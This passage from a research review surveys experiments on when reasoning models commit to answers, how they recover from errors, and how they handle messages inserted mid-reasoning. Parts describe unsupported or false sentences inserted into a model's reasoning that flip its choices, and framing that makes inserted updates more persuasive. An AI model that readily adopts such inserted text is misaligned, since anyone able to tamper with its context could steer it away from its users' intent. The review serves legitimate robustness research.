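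In one small experiment, a model's activations sometimes indicated a different answer from the one it then gave. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and letting it think at length first hardly helped. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In five of the six examined runs that went on to recommend driving, the oracle answered "walk" just before the recommendation. It answered "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated prompts. Six runs on one question are very little evidence, but they fit the idea that the model has a default answer it can still override late.

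### Two kinds of post-training on related models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared Qwen2.5 Instruct models with DeepSeek's reasoning-distilled versions of Qwen2.5 at three sizes, to vary the post-training within one model family. They tracked the answer during the reasoning with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations directly into probabilities for the next token. They treated the model as committed at a step if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the text by then. Their score is the share of steps on which the internal and written signs agree.

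| Size | Qwen2.5 Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| 14 billion | 50.1% | 55.7% |
| 32 billion | 66.3% | 55.7% |

There is no consistent effect. The drop at the largest size comes almost entirely from one of the seven benchmarks, a harder version of MMLU, where agreement fell from 89.7% to 23.1%. Without it, the average difference is about one point. That benchmark looks unreliable in this study, because all nine models tested on it scored either below 26% or above 89%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored low while smaller and larger Qwen models scored high. A quirk in how the logit lens reads answer letters seems a more likely cause than a real difference in commitment.

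The kinds of mismatch between the internal signal and the text did change at 32 billion parameters. Steps where the text continued after the internal signal had stopped moving fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of all mismatches, while strong conflicts between the two rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. These categories overlap, and they don't measure how early the answer settles. Both models in each pair had undergone post-training, so Li and colleagues could not measure its overall effect or isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

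### An agent choosing its next move

An agent's reasoning may settle on an action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At each turn the model saw the whole grid, reasoned, and chose one of four directions. The researchers used forced answering at many points in the reasoning to find when the model's preferred move stopped changing.

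The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the text announced a choice, the model's preference had nearly always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier. Before settling, the model changed its preferred move six times on average. The average probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

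Okcu and colleagues describe this rise as gradual, whereas Scalena and colleagues found a sharp jump in the same model. Differences in the tasks and in how traces were selected may explain some of the discrepancy. Averaging may explain more, because the average of a thousand sharp jumps at different points is a smooth curve.

They then tested whether the model's preference could still change. At 240 points in the reasoning, they inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, then made the model choose immediately. They report results for the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model eventually made.

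| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. When the favoured move has a probability of 0.95, it is at least 19 times as likely as any other, so in most of the hardest cases the inserted sentence overcame odds of at least 19 to 1. Confidence made the model less likely to change its choice, as the Bayesian argument in the first section predicts, but didn't prevent it from doing so.

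The inserted sentence offered no argument and looked like part of the model's own reasoning. Following it shows suggestibility as much as responsiveness, since the second choice was often worse than the first. It also doesn't show whether the model would have caught the bad suggestion if it had been free to keep reasoning.

Changing the reasoning text altered the model's move far more reliably than changing its activations. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of about 0.60–0.67 to the move that went with that reasoning, compared with 0.13–0.17 for the move it had originally made in the current grid. Steering the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push. Replacing all of those activations with ones from another decision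 worked in only 20.8% of cases. Yet a probe could read from the same activations how decided the model was, so activations that reveal a decision don't necessarily control it.

These results concern single moves, because the model received no record of its earlier moves or reasoning. An agent that carries its plan forward could stay committed to a mistake for many turns, and this design could not detect that.

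### Addition at three stages of training

Dalton applied forced answering to successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. The task was to add two numbers of two, four or six digits. Addition is useful because the experimenter knows every intermediate result, including each carried digit, and can check the answer exactly.

In one experiment, the SFT and RLVR checkpoints each wrote out their reasoning for 100 problems with two or four digits. Each checkpoint then received both sets of reasoning, cut off at different points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

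| Model answering | Reasoning written by | No reasoning | First two-thirds | All reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 99 | 19 | 89 |
| SFT | RLVR | 99 | 22 | 96 |
| RLVR | SFT | 98 | 20 | 91 |
| RLVR | RLVR | 98 | 17 | 95 |

Both models could give almost every answer straight away. Two-thirds of the way through the working, they could give about a fifth of them, and by the end they could give most of them again. Dalton found the same drop and recovery in a larger test on four- and six-digit problems. It appeared with reasoning written by each of the three checkpoints and with each checkpoint answering, even when the written reasoning went on to reach the correct sum.

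The dip can occur because a prefix that ends in the middle of a column sum makes partial results likely to come next, so a model that must answer there may give one of them. It does not mean that the model had forgotten the answer or that the trace was heading for a mistake. Resampling would not produce such a dip. Among traces selected for ending correctly, the share of resampled continuations that end correctly can only rise or stay level on average, provided that the same model continues them in the same way. Suppose half of all continuations end correctly, and the next sentence will move that share to 80% or 20% with equal probability. Four-fifths of the traces that turn out to be correct pass through the 80% branch, so their average share rises to 68%.

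To measure when traces commit, Dalton used the 77 four- and six-digit problems for which every checkpoint had produced usable reasoning. A trace counts as committed from the first point after which every forced answer is correct. Dalton calculated the share of committed traces separately for each combination of the model that wrote the reasoning, the model that answered and the length of the numbers. The share ranged from 0% to 18.8% halfway through the reasoning, from 0% to 44.4% at 80% of the way through, and from 40.0% to 84.4% at the end.

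These figures show no evidence that DPO or RLVR makes the model settle on correct answers early. But the definition of commitment counts only correct answers, so the figures don't measure early commitment to a wrong one, which is the behaviour that would make a model resist correction. If the model drops a carry a third of the way through and gives the same wrong sum at every later cut, the trace counts as never committed.

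The study also covers only one small model and one simple task, and it did not test a base model, so it cannot show what the first round of post-training did. Each stage used different data as well as a different method. The RLVR checkpoint often failed to stop writing on six-digit problems, and Dalton left out unfinished traces, which removed many of the harder cases. The task may also partly explain the late commitment, since the final sum isn't complete until the last column is added, whereas an answer to a science question can appear early and be followed by a long check.

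Both the SFT and the RLVR checkpoint could answer most of the sums directly, but Dalton's probes predicted the digits of the result from the activations at the end of the prompt no better than always guessing the most common digit. So a failed probe does not show that the answer is unavailable to the model. The probes predicted the carried digits with about 71–74% accuracy, and did about equally well at both checkpoints. For incoming carries, guessing would have been 57% accurate. Steering along the direction for a carried digit had no measurable effect on the answer.

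The models' measured dependence on the written steps increased with later training. Dalton blocked access to one reasoning step at a time and measured how much the predictions for the next step changed. The change averaged 0.75 nats after SFT, 1.32 after DPO and 1.42 after RLVR. A model that had already decided on its answer and was only filling in the working should depend less on that working. However, the measure tends to be larger when a model's predictions are more concentrated, so part of the increase may reflect that concentration rather than greater use of the text.

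The most direct test of whether a model can recover from an error used ten problems from the set of 100. Both checkpoints could answer these problems correctly without reasoning, but the SFT checkpoint reached a wrong answer when it wrote out its reasoning. Dalton gave each checkpoint that complete wrong reasoning and let it continue to the final answer. The SFT checkpoint repeated the error in all ten cases, while the RLVR checkpoint repeated it in seven and answered correctly in three.

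This difference is the opposite of what we would expect if later post-training made models more rigid, but three cases out of ten could easily be chance. If the two checkpoints were equally likely to recover, three differences would all favor the same checkpoint a quarter of the time. The accuracy figures also imply that the RLVR checkpoint gave a wrong answer after two of the 90 correct SFT traces, compared with one for the SFT checkpoint, so departing from the supplied reasoning more often made it only two points more accurate overall.

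The SFT checkpoint wrote all ten wrong traces, so the RLVR checkpoint may have recovered more often simply because it was reading text it would not have written itself. A fair comparison would also give each model errors written by the other. Dalton did not run this test on the DPO checkpoint, so even if the difference is real, it could have arisen during preference training rather than RLVR.

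## Recovering from a wrong start

Dalton's replay of ten wrong addition traces was too small to show whether later training helps a model recover from an error. Larger experiments suggest that it can, and that recovery depends mainly on whether the training included errors to recover from. Instruction-tuned models often fail to correct an error in their own text that they would correct in a user's message. Training on long reasoning traces removes most of this difference, and reinforcement learning that starts from failed attempts makes a wrong start less damaging.

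### Why an early error tends to persist

A language model continues from its own text, so an early error usually makes it more likely to write text that agrees with the error. This effect is called self-consistency pressure.

Suppose half of all writers never check their work, and the other half have a 50% chance of correcting an error in each new sentence. The first sentence after an error then has a 25% chance of correcting it. If it doesn't, the writer is more likely to be one who never checks, so the chance drops to 17% for the following sentence, then to 10% and 6%. A model that predicted such writing perfectly would become less likely to correct an error the longer it went uncorrected, even if the model could easily work out the right answer.

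Who made the error also matters. A reply will probably correct a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but an answer that makes the same error will more often end or carry on without correcting it. A model that learns to predict both kinds of text can learn to correct users' errors but leave those in its own answers.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this difference. In one condition, Tsui wrote an error into the model's own reply and let the model continue. In the other, the same error appeared in the user's message and the model wrote a new reply. The test used three sets of questions:

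- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer
- 1,313 grade-school word problems, with a reasoning error that GPT-4.1 had introduced
- 448 harder mathematics problems, with errors from real model outputs.

The self-correction blind spot is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A score of 0% means the model does equally well in both conditions, and 100% means it never recovers from the error in its own reply. The 14 open models that answer without a long reasoning phase averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, scored 41.4%.

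Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The table shows the 14 models' average accuracy.

| Condition | Trivial questions (%) | Word problems (%) | Harder mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
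| Error in the model's reply, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |

The models could evidently correct most of these errors but often didn't unless prompted. This fits the idea that models have a default continuation, which a small change to the prefix can override.

However, the blind spot may arise partly because models stop writing before they can correct the error. The inserted reply to a trivial question is already a complete answer, so a model can fail by ending its turn there, as one does in Tsui's example. A model is unlikely to stop right after "Wait" or "But". When the error appears in a user message, the model also gets a new turn, in which it can solve the problem from scratch without examining the error. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of starting a new turn.

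Tsui also measured the average difference in two models' activations between errors in their own replies and errors in the user's message, then subtracted that difference while each model processed an error in its own reply. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, still below the 65.2% it reached when the error was in the user's message. A random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works differently.

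Inserted errors may also be easier to fix than a model's own. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then put them in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3–10.8% of cases, and some of those may have been lucky second attempts. Evidently, the models couldn't correct most of these errors, whether they appeared in the user's message or in the model's own output. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results also don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

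### Whether post-training causes the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the data used for post-training. In five common instruction-tuning datasets, the median example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In two large sets of reasoning traces, the median example contains 30 and 170 of them, respectively. The comparison is crude, because reasoning traces are much longer and "However" often has nothing to do with correcting a mistake.

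Tsui's fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces shrank its blind spot by 76.0%. The score fell partly because the model got worse at correcting errors in the user's message, with accuracy dropping from 80% to 68% on trivial questions and from 65% to 56% on word problems. But its accuracy at correcting errors in its own reply rose far more, from 14% to 62% on trivial questions and from 2% to 36% on word problems. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model must have learned something more general than how to fix particular sums.

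DeepSeek's reasoning-distilled models show the same pattern. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version starts from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its SFT data consist of reasoning traces that include mistakes and corrections. When the error was in the model's reply to a word problem, the distilled model reached the right answer 60% of the time and the Instruct model 2%. SFT on suitable examples can therefore greatly reduce the blind spot without reinforcement learning on the model itself.

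Models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning generally had a blind spot close to zero. In some cases it was slightly negative, meaning they did better when the error was in their own reply than when it was in the user's message. Qwen3 can answer with its reasoning phase on or off. With the error in its own reply, Qwen3-14B averaged 12% accuracy with reasoning off and 84% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised accuracy to 87%. So the same post-trained weights can recover very poorly or very well, depending on the format of the reply.

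Tsui tested no base models, so these results don't show whether instruction tuning creates the blind spot or base models already have it. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) provides part of the missing comparison. The researchers took 40 checkpoints saved during OLMo-2's pretraining and gave them chains of reasoning that contained errors, followed by "Wait,". The model corrected at least one error the researchers had introduced in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and task, and at least one of its own errors in 154 of 240. Counting a single success is a very lenient measure, since some tasks had thousands of items, but accuracy also rose steadily with more pretraining.

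Base models can therefore correct errors when prompted, but they seldom do so on their own. *From Emergence to Control*, a 2025 paper on self-reflection, found that a base model spontaneously reconsidered its reasoning in only about 0.6% of cases on MATH500, far less often than models with reasoning training. Post-training is thus unlikely to remove an existing habit of self-correction from base models, though instruction tuning could still make such corrections rarer. To test this, an experimenter would have to give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same errors, with and without "Wait".

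### Reinforcement learning from failed attempts

Ordinary RLVR gives a model little practice in recovering from errors on problems it has nearly mastered, because a group of attempts that all succeed teaches it nothing. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) call such problems saturated in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, and propose starting attempts partway through a failed solution.

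Kim and colleagues started with DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning-distilled Qwen model, which wrote 128 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. For 2,147 of the problems, between 121 and 127 of the solutions were correct. They took one failed solution to each of these problems and tested how often the model succeeded when it continued from the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. They kept the prefix whose success rate was closest to 50%, where rewards vary most, and trained the model with RLVR to continue from it. A version that needed less compute always used the first half of the failed solution.

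For comparison, they trained one copy of the same starting model on the saturated problems in the usual way, and another copy on 2,147 medium problems, which the starting model solved about half the time.

The recovery test used the 131 MATH500 questions on which each of the five models had produced at least one right and one wrong answer in 32 attempts. For each question, each model received the beginning of one of its own wrong solutions and wrote 32 continuations. A second test used the beginnings of right solutions. The table shows accuracy when models received the first 30% of a solution.

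| Model | No prefix (%) | After a wrong start (%) | Change (points) | After a right start (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.3 | 38.3 | −12.0 | 70.3 | +20.0 |
| RLVR on saturated problems | 51.9 | 38.8 | −13.1 | 68.4 | +16.5 |
| RLVR on medium problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | −16.9 | 72.2 | +19.1 |
| RLVR from failed prefixes, 50% success | 53.4 | 46.9 | −6.5 | 65.5 | +12.1 |
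| RLVR from failed prefixes, first half | 52.9 | 49.6 | −3.3 | 65.2 | +12.3 |

Training from failed prefixes cut the damage from a wrong start by roughly half or more. It also reduced the benefit of a correct start, which Kim and colleagues describe as a mild trade-off.

The two effects are closely linked, though. Let a be a model's accuracy on a question, R its accuracy when it continues from its own right solutions, and W its accuracy when it continues from its own wrong ones. As in the earlier resampling example, continuing from a random mixture of its own prefixes should leave accuracy unchanged on average:

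a = aR + (1 − a)W,

which rearranges to

a(R − a) = (1 − a)(a − W).

When a is 50%, the gain from right starts equals the loss from wrong ones. A model that loses less from wrong starts must therefore gain less from right ones, unless its overall accuracy changes. This rule is exact when every prefix has the same number of tokens, but it is approximate here because Kim and colleagues cut each solution at a percentage of its length and averaged over questions of different difficulty. In all five models, the average gain was larger than the average loss.

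The gap between accuracy after a right start and after a wrong one measures how much the first 30% of a solution determines the answer. It was 32 points for the starting model, 30 after RLVR on saturated problems and 36 after RLVR on medium problems. After training from failed prefixes, it was 19 points in one version and 16 in the other. Training from failures made the answer depend less on the opening steps, while ordinary RLVR made little difference. With only one prefix of each kind per question, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

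Higher benchmark accuracy didn't guarantee better recovery. RLVR on medium-difficulty problems raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.0%, close to the 44.5% reached by training from failed prefixes, but the model trained on medium-difficulty problems lost the most accuracy when given a wrong start.

Part of the difference may come from testing each model on its own failures. A stronger model makes fewer easy mistakes, so the mistakes it still makes may be harder to recover from. This could explain the larger loss after training on medium problems. But this method could also favour the models trained from failed prefixes. If they had learned to fix early mistakes, their remaining failures would tend to come from late mistakes, and the first 30% might contain no mistake. Their advantage persisted at longer prefixes, which makes this explanation less likely.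 A fairer test would give every model the same set of wrong prefixes, drawn from all five models.

The training was also biased because every prefix came from a failed attempt. A model could earn reward by departing from any prefix it received, whether right or wrong. Mixing correct prefixes into the training would show whether the model can learn to tell them from wrong ones. The experiments cover only mathematics and one small model.

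### Less variety and better recovery

Ordinary RLVR can also improve recovery, even as it makes a model's outputs less varied. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained two models to solve mazes, with SFT on 30,000 program-generated solutions, then with RLVR on 12,000 mazes. After RLVR, the models' routes varied less, but when the researchers placed them at a dead end, the average probability of stepping back rose from 6.5% to 16.9% in SmolLM3-3B and from 0.7% to 15.4% in Qwen3-8B. Recovery was still poor. Qwen3-8B's recorded probability of stepping back was zero at 1,824 of about 2,500 dead ends, compared with 2,422 before RLVR.

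The researchers found a similar pattern in mathematics. They trained two reasoning-distilled models further with RLVR and sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 shared points in a solution. After RLVR, the continuations fell into fewer groups with distinct meanings. The researchers then inserted an irrelevant step from another problem into a partial solution. RLVR raised the share of cases in which the answer stayed right from 7.7% to 13.2% in Qwen3-8B and from 9.0% to 13.2% in Gemma-3-12B.

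Higher accuracy explains some of this increase, but probably not all of it. Without the irrelevant step, Gemma was right 23.6% of the time before RLVR and 26.4% after. The share of these right answers that it still reached with the step inserted therefore rose from about 38% to 50%. This is direct evidence against treating low variety as a sign of poor recovery. However, the inserted steps came from unrelated problems, so they may be easier to reject than a plausible mistake in the model's own working.

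Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, used a similar test on 15 open models. They interrupted a model's correct reasoning with a passage it had written for a different question, then let it continue. On mathematics questions that every model normally solved in all eight attempts, average accuracy fell to 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark results but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%. AM-Thinking-32B's training had included reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't guarantee good recovery.

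The interruption did the most harm when it came before the model had written anything about the real question. When Li and Goyal kept the model's first paragraph, which usually restates the question, average recovery exceeded 83.5% in all but two models. Some apparent failures to recover may therefore happen because the model has lost track of which question it is answering.

In a controlled comparison, they also trained two small Qwen2.5 models on correct reasoning from AM-Thinking-32B until further SFT brought little improvement, then applied GRPO. GRPO raised recovery by 15.3–28.9%, while benchmark scores rose by 5.4–7.6%. They suggest that reinforcement learning helps because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them, but they did not test this explanation.

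### Errors need repairs

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove a version of this explanation for a simple model that searches for a path through a graph. The graph forks into W branches, each with K stages, and at each stage L parallel edges join the same two points. SFT trains the model only on shortest paths to the target, so the training data has no examples of returning from a wrong branch. RLVR rewards the model for reaching the target, with a penalty for length, and lets it learn from its own wrong turns.

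A model trained only on shortest paths can leave a wrong branch only by wandering. At each of the K stages on the way back, one edge leads towards the fork and L edges lead back towards the dead end, so the expected search time grows in proportion to W·Lᴷ. After RLVR, it grows in proportion to W·K. With five parallel edges and three stages, the factor multiplying W falls from 125 to 3.

The result depends on leaving returns out of the SFT data. Wei and Kim also prove that SFT on paths produced by the RLVR model teaches efficient backtracking. Like Tsui's fine-tuning experiment, this proof supports the conclusion that SFT can teach recovery if its examples show how to recover. But the simple model in the proof chooses its next edge from the current edge alone, so the proof doesn't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

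Uncorrected errors in SFT data are harmful. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on worked solutions with mistakes in the working, the final answer or both. When every example contained a mistake, the model solved 13.8% of problems within two attempts, compared with 43.6% after training on clean examples.

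Li and Goyal trained small models on only the correct solutions of three teachers. The students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less well than those of QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, although all three groups had similar benchmark scores. Li and Goyal conclude that a teacher can pass on a weakness through data that contain no errors. But a solution with the right answer can still include a wrong turn and its repair, so the result may not contradict the need for errors in the training data. The teachers may differ in how often they write such solutions. Counting the repairs in each teacher's solutions and training students on sets with equal numbers of repairs would show whether repairs explain the difference.

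## New information inserted while a model is reasoning

A model that repairs its own mistakes may still mishandle information that arrives from outside while it is working. In experiments with open reasoning models, accuracy often fell sharply when a correction to the question appeared partway through the reasoning, especially when it appeared near the end. The unusual way the experimenters delivered the corrections probably explains part of the fall. In search tasks, training on questions that change partway through removes much of the difficulty. Reinforcement learning on questions that never change may make a model worse at following a change, but the clearest evidence comes from one model out of four.

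Users can already interrupt commercial systems this way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) describes a coding model that users can redirect while it works, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a model that shows its plan first so users can redirect it mid-response.

### Stopping a trace and adding a message

The most thorough test comes from Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small 1.2, a model from the French company Mistral. The tasks were grade-school word problems (GSM8K), MATH500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and recent programming problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench. Each test had three steps:

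1. The model reasons about a question to the end, which shows how long its trace is.
2. The experimenters keep only the first part of the trace, a fraction X that ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.
3. They add a message and let the model continue to a new answer.

If a trace has 10,000 tokens and X is 0.3, the model continues from its own first 3,000 tokens plus the message. With an empty message, accuracy should stay close to normal, because resampling a continuation doesn't change average accuracy. A large fall in accuracy is therefore due to the message.

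Wu and colleagues used three kinds of message:

- A **hard stop** closes the reasoning, as in forced answering. A stricter version also writes the first characters of the answer, such as the opening of the box that holds a mathematical result.
- A **request to hurry** asks for an answer as soon as possible but lets the model keep reasoning.
- An **update** changes the problem.

To create the updates, the researchers had GPT-5 alter several conditions of each existing problem and write an update that would restore the original. They checked every pair by hand. The model being tested starts with the altered version and receives the update later. In one altered problem, a triangle has two sides of 10 units and a third side of prime length, and the model has to find the smallest possible perimeter, which is 22. The update changes the two sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third, and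 asks for the largest perimeter, which is 31. A model that ignores the update will wrongly answer 22.

The correct answers are those of well-known benchmark problems, so a model might simply remember them. When Wu and colleagues gave the models the altered problems without any update, the models almost never produced the original answers, which shows that they were solving the altered problems. An update might still help a model remember the original answer, because it restores the original conditions. If it does, the models are less responsive to updates than their scores suggest.

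### Hard stops and requests to hurry

Later hard stops generally led to better answers. On the harder tasks, an early stop could make the final answer up to ten times longer than usual, because the model kept reasoning in the answer. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. The stricter version of the stop shortened answers in mathematics but made them somewhat less accurate. It had little effect in programming, where the models often reasoned in code comments. In one program, the model used dozens of lines of comments to propose, test and reject rules for deciding whether a road is essential to the shortest route.

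The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one question, Chris is 4, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. When forced to answer at once, the model gave Caroline's age as 12. It then wrote out the steps and ended with 24, the intended answer, so a model does not always stick to an answer it has already written.

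Leakage also complicates the forced-answering tests described earlier. If an experimenter only closes the reasoning block and the model reasons for another thousand tokens in its answer, the test measures what the model can work out from that point rather than what it had already decided. The same caution applies to *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026), which measures the quality of answers after fixed amounts of reasoning.

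Requests to hurry did little harm on the easier mathematics sets, but on AIME and programming problems they reduced accuracy by up to 30%, mostly because some models stopped reasoning almost at once. Wu and colleagues call this panic, which they define as closing the reasoning after using less than 1% of the space left. On AIME, gpt-oss-20b panicked in 27% of cases when the request came a tenth of the way through, 31% at three-tenths and 5% at nine-tenths. In programming, its rate was between 5% and 8% throughout. The larger gpt-oss-120b panicked more often than gpt-oss-20b (53% against 31%), while Qwen3-8B panicked in only 4% of AIME cases at three-tenths.

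"Panic" may be the wrong word for some of this behavior. The inserted message is in the first person and ends with a promise to "deliver the solution without delay", so if a model stops reasoning at once, its output is consistent with what appear to be its own words. The paper's example of panic also shows an arithmetic slip more than a lack of reasoning. In a lottery problem, gpt-oss had already found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that one wins the grand prize. After the request to hurry, it restated both numbers correctly, then divided 1/210 by 115/210 and got 1/105 instead of 1/115.

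### Updates and self-doubt

Updates lowered accuracy more than requests to hurry did, and late updates lowered it the most, by up to 60%. Wu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell with later updates when they compared problems with traces of similar length, so the decline isn't just a result of hard problems having longer traces. For web agents, *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found a similar decline in smaller models but not in the largest ones.

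The paper's main example is a programming problem in which a jury gives each band a score in the range [0, y]. Partway through the reasoning, an update gives the range as [1, y]. The first range has y + 1 possible scores and the second has y, so any count based on the old range will be too high. Qwen3, Magistral and gpt-oss all had a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start, which said that the user might send updates in this format and that the model should use them. In the example, the model still rereads the problem statement, which gives the range as [0, y], and goes back and forth about which version is right. Wu and colleagues call this behaviour self-doubt.

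The researchers attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates inserted 30% of the way through the reasoning to self-doubt. It was more common in mathematics than in programming, and gpt-oss-20b showed very little of it, although gpt-oss-120b showed some. A classifier based on GPT-5 identified the doubt and agreed with the researchers' own labels in 88% of 50 cases.

But the classifier was run only on the failures, so its results don't show whether doubt is more common when a model fails. Suppose a model fails on 40 of 100 updates and expresses doubt in 32 of those failures (80%). If it also expresses doubt in 48 of the 60 successes, doubt is equally common in both groups and probably has nothing to do with failing. A model might question an update, reread the problem and then accept the change. Even the doubting model in the jury example later works out that there are y possible scores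 under the new range.

Another example in the paper's appendix appears to pair a problem with reasoning from a different one. The problem is about colouring the corners of an octagon and has a correct answer of 371, but the reasoning counts ways to colour the sides of four unit squares and arrives at 82, which is the right answer to the squares problem. If the trace does come from that problem, the model got the right answer despite expressing doubt about an update.

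A remedy that Wu and colleagues call prompt guidance provides stronger evidence that doubt matters. They surrounded the update with a few sentences written as if by the model, stating that it had received an update, had verified that the update came from the user, and would now revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH500 but only reduced it on AIME and programming problems, and Qwen3 remained particularly fragile in programming. In most cases, continuing with the guided update took fewer tokens than starting again. In programming, the total for gpt-oss-20b never exceeded 110% of the tokens used without an interruption.

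A few words can evidently change what a model does next, as "Wait" did in Tsui's experiments, but it is less clear which words matter. The guidance contains the name of the source, a claim to have checked it, and the opening of a new line of reasoning. A reworded version worked equally well, but it included all three elements too. The third element alone might account for much of the effect, since a model that has just introduced its updated reasoning is likely to go on to write it.

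The guidance would probably also make a false update more persuasive. Every update in the study was true and necessary, so a model could score perfectly by accepting whatever it was told. In Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment, one unsupported sentence usually changed gpt-oss-20b's preferred move. The same model's low rate of doubt in the update study may reflect a general readiness to accept inserted text more than good judgement about updates.

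On the easier mathematics sets, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B handled updates well, while Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its accuracy. On AIME, the larger models lost accuracy too.

### Whether the doubt is reasonable

In ordinary use, a user's message does not appear inside a model's reasoning, and the model has probably seen few, if any, training examples where one does. It is also reasonable for the model to discount text in its reasoning that contradicts the question, because such text is usually a mistake.

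That suspicion helps when the inserted text is wrong. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models on problems they had all solved, changing one step of each model's reasoning. Some changes added a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, while others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of reasoning about another topic. After nearly every kind of change, the models gave the right answer in most of their eight continuations. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check" became more common after many of the insertions and helped the models recover, though random or misleading text could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning in a different style made these expressions rarer and lowered accuracy.

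In one study, false insertions did more harm when they came early in the reasoning, and in the other, true updates failed more often when they came late. Both results would follow if inserted text had less influence when more reasoning came before it, since the earlier reasoning would help a model resist a false statement but also keep it on the old answer after the problem changed. This fits the idea that models become more committed as they write, but the comparison is loose because the studies used mostly different models and very different insertions.

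Wu and colleagues also tested the usual way of delivering an update, which is to close the reasoning and add a new user message. This worked better than placing the bare update inside the reasoning, even though the message included no statement that anyone had verified the update. The format therefore explains part of the loss. The new message still did slightly worse than an update with prompt guidance, and the difference was largest for Magistral on the easier mathematics sets. Some of the remaining loss may come from the change of turn, because Qwen3 and Magistral often failed to reopen and close their reasoning correctly after it. Wu and colleagues accepted correct answers in any format, but confusion over the format may also have damaged the reasoning.

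The researchers could not run the full test on commercial models because the developers do not let outsiders edit the models' reasoning. Instead, they switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thinking and its answer in separate fields of the visible reply. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared. But the model was much weaker in this mode than with its normal reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles an interruption in ordinary use.

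None of these comparisons show whether post-training caused the problem. Wu and colleagues tested no base models and no checkpoints from before reinforcement learning. They found the same patterns in two of DeepSeek's reasoning-distilled Llama models, which learned to reason through SFT alone, so the weakness can appear without reinforcement learning on the model itself. Researchers could use the Olmo 3 Think checkpoints to run the ideal test from the first section at each training stage, sending true and false updates as ordinary user messages.

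### Training with interruptions

If unfamiliarity is the main problem, training on interruptions should help. Wu and colleagues leave such training to later work, and several 2026 projects have tried it.

In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) try to build a voice assistant that reasons while the user is still talking. Whenever new text arrives, their system closes the model's reasoning, adds the text as a normal chat message, and lets the model resume with its earlier reasoning still in view. When a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Denver, the assistant can look up the forecast before the user finishes the sentence. Most of the new text completes a request rather than contradicting one, so this is an easier test than an update that overturns the problem.

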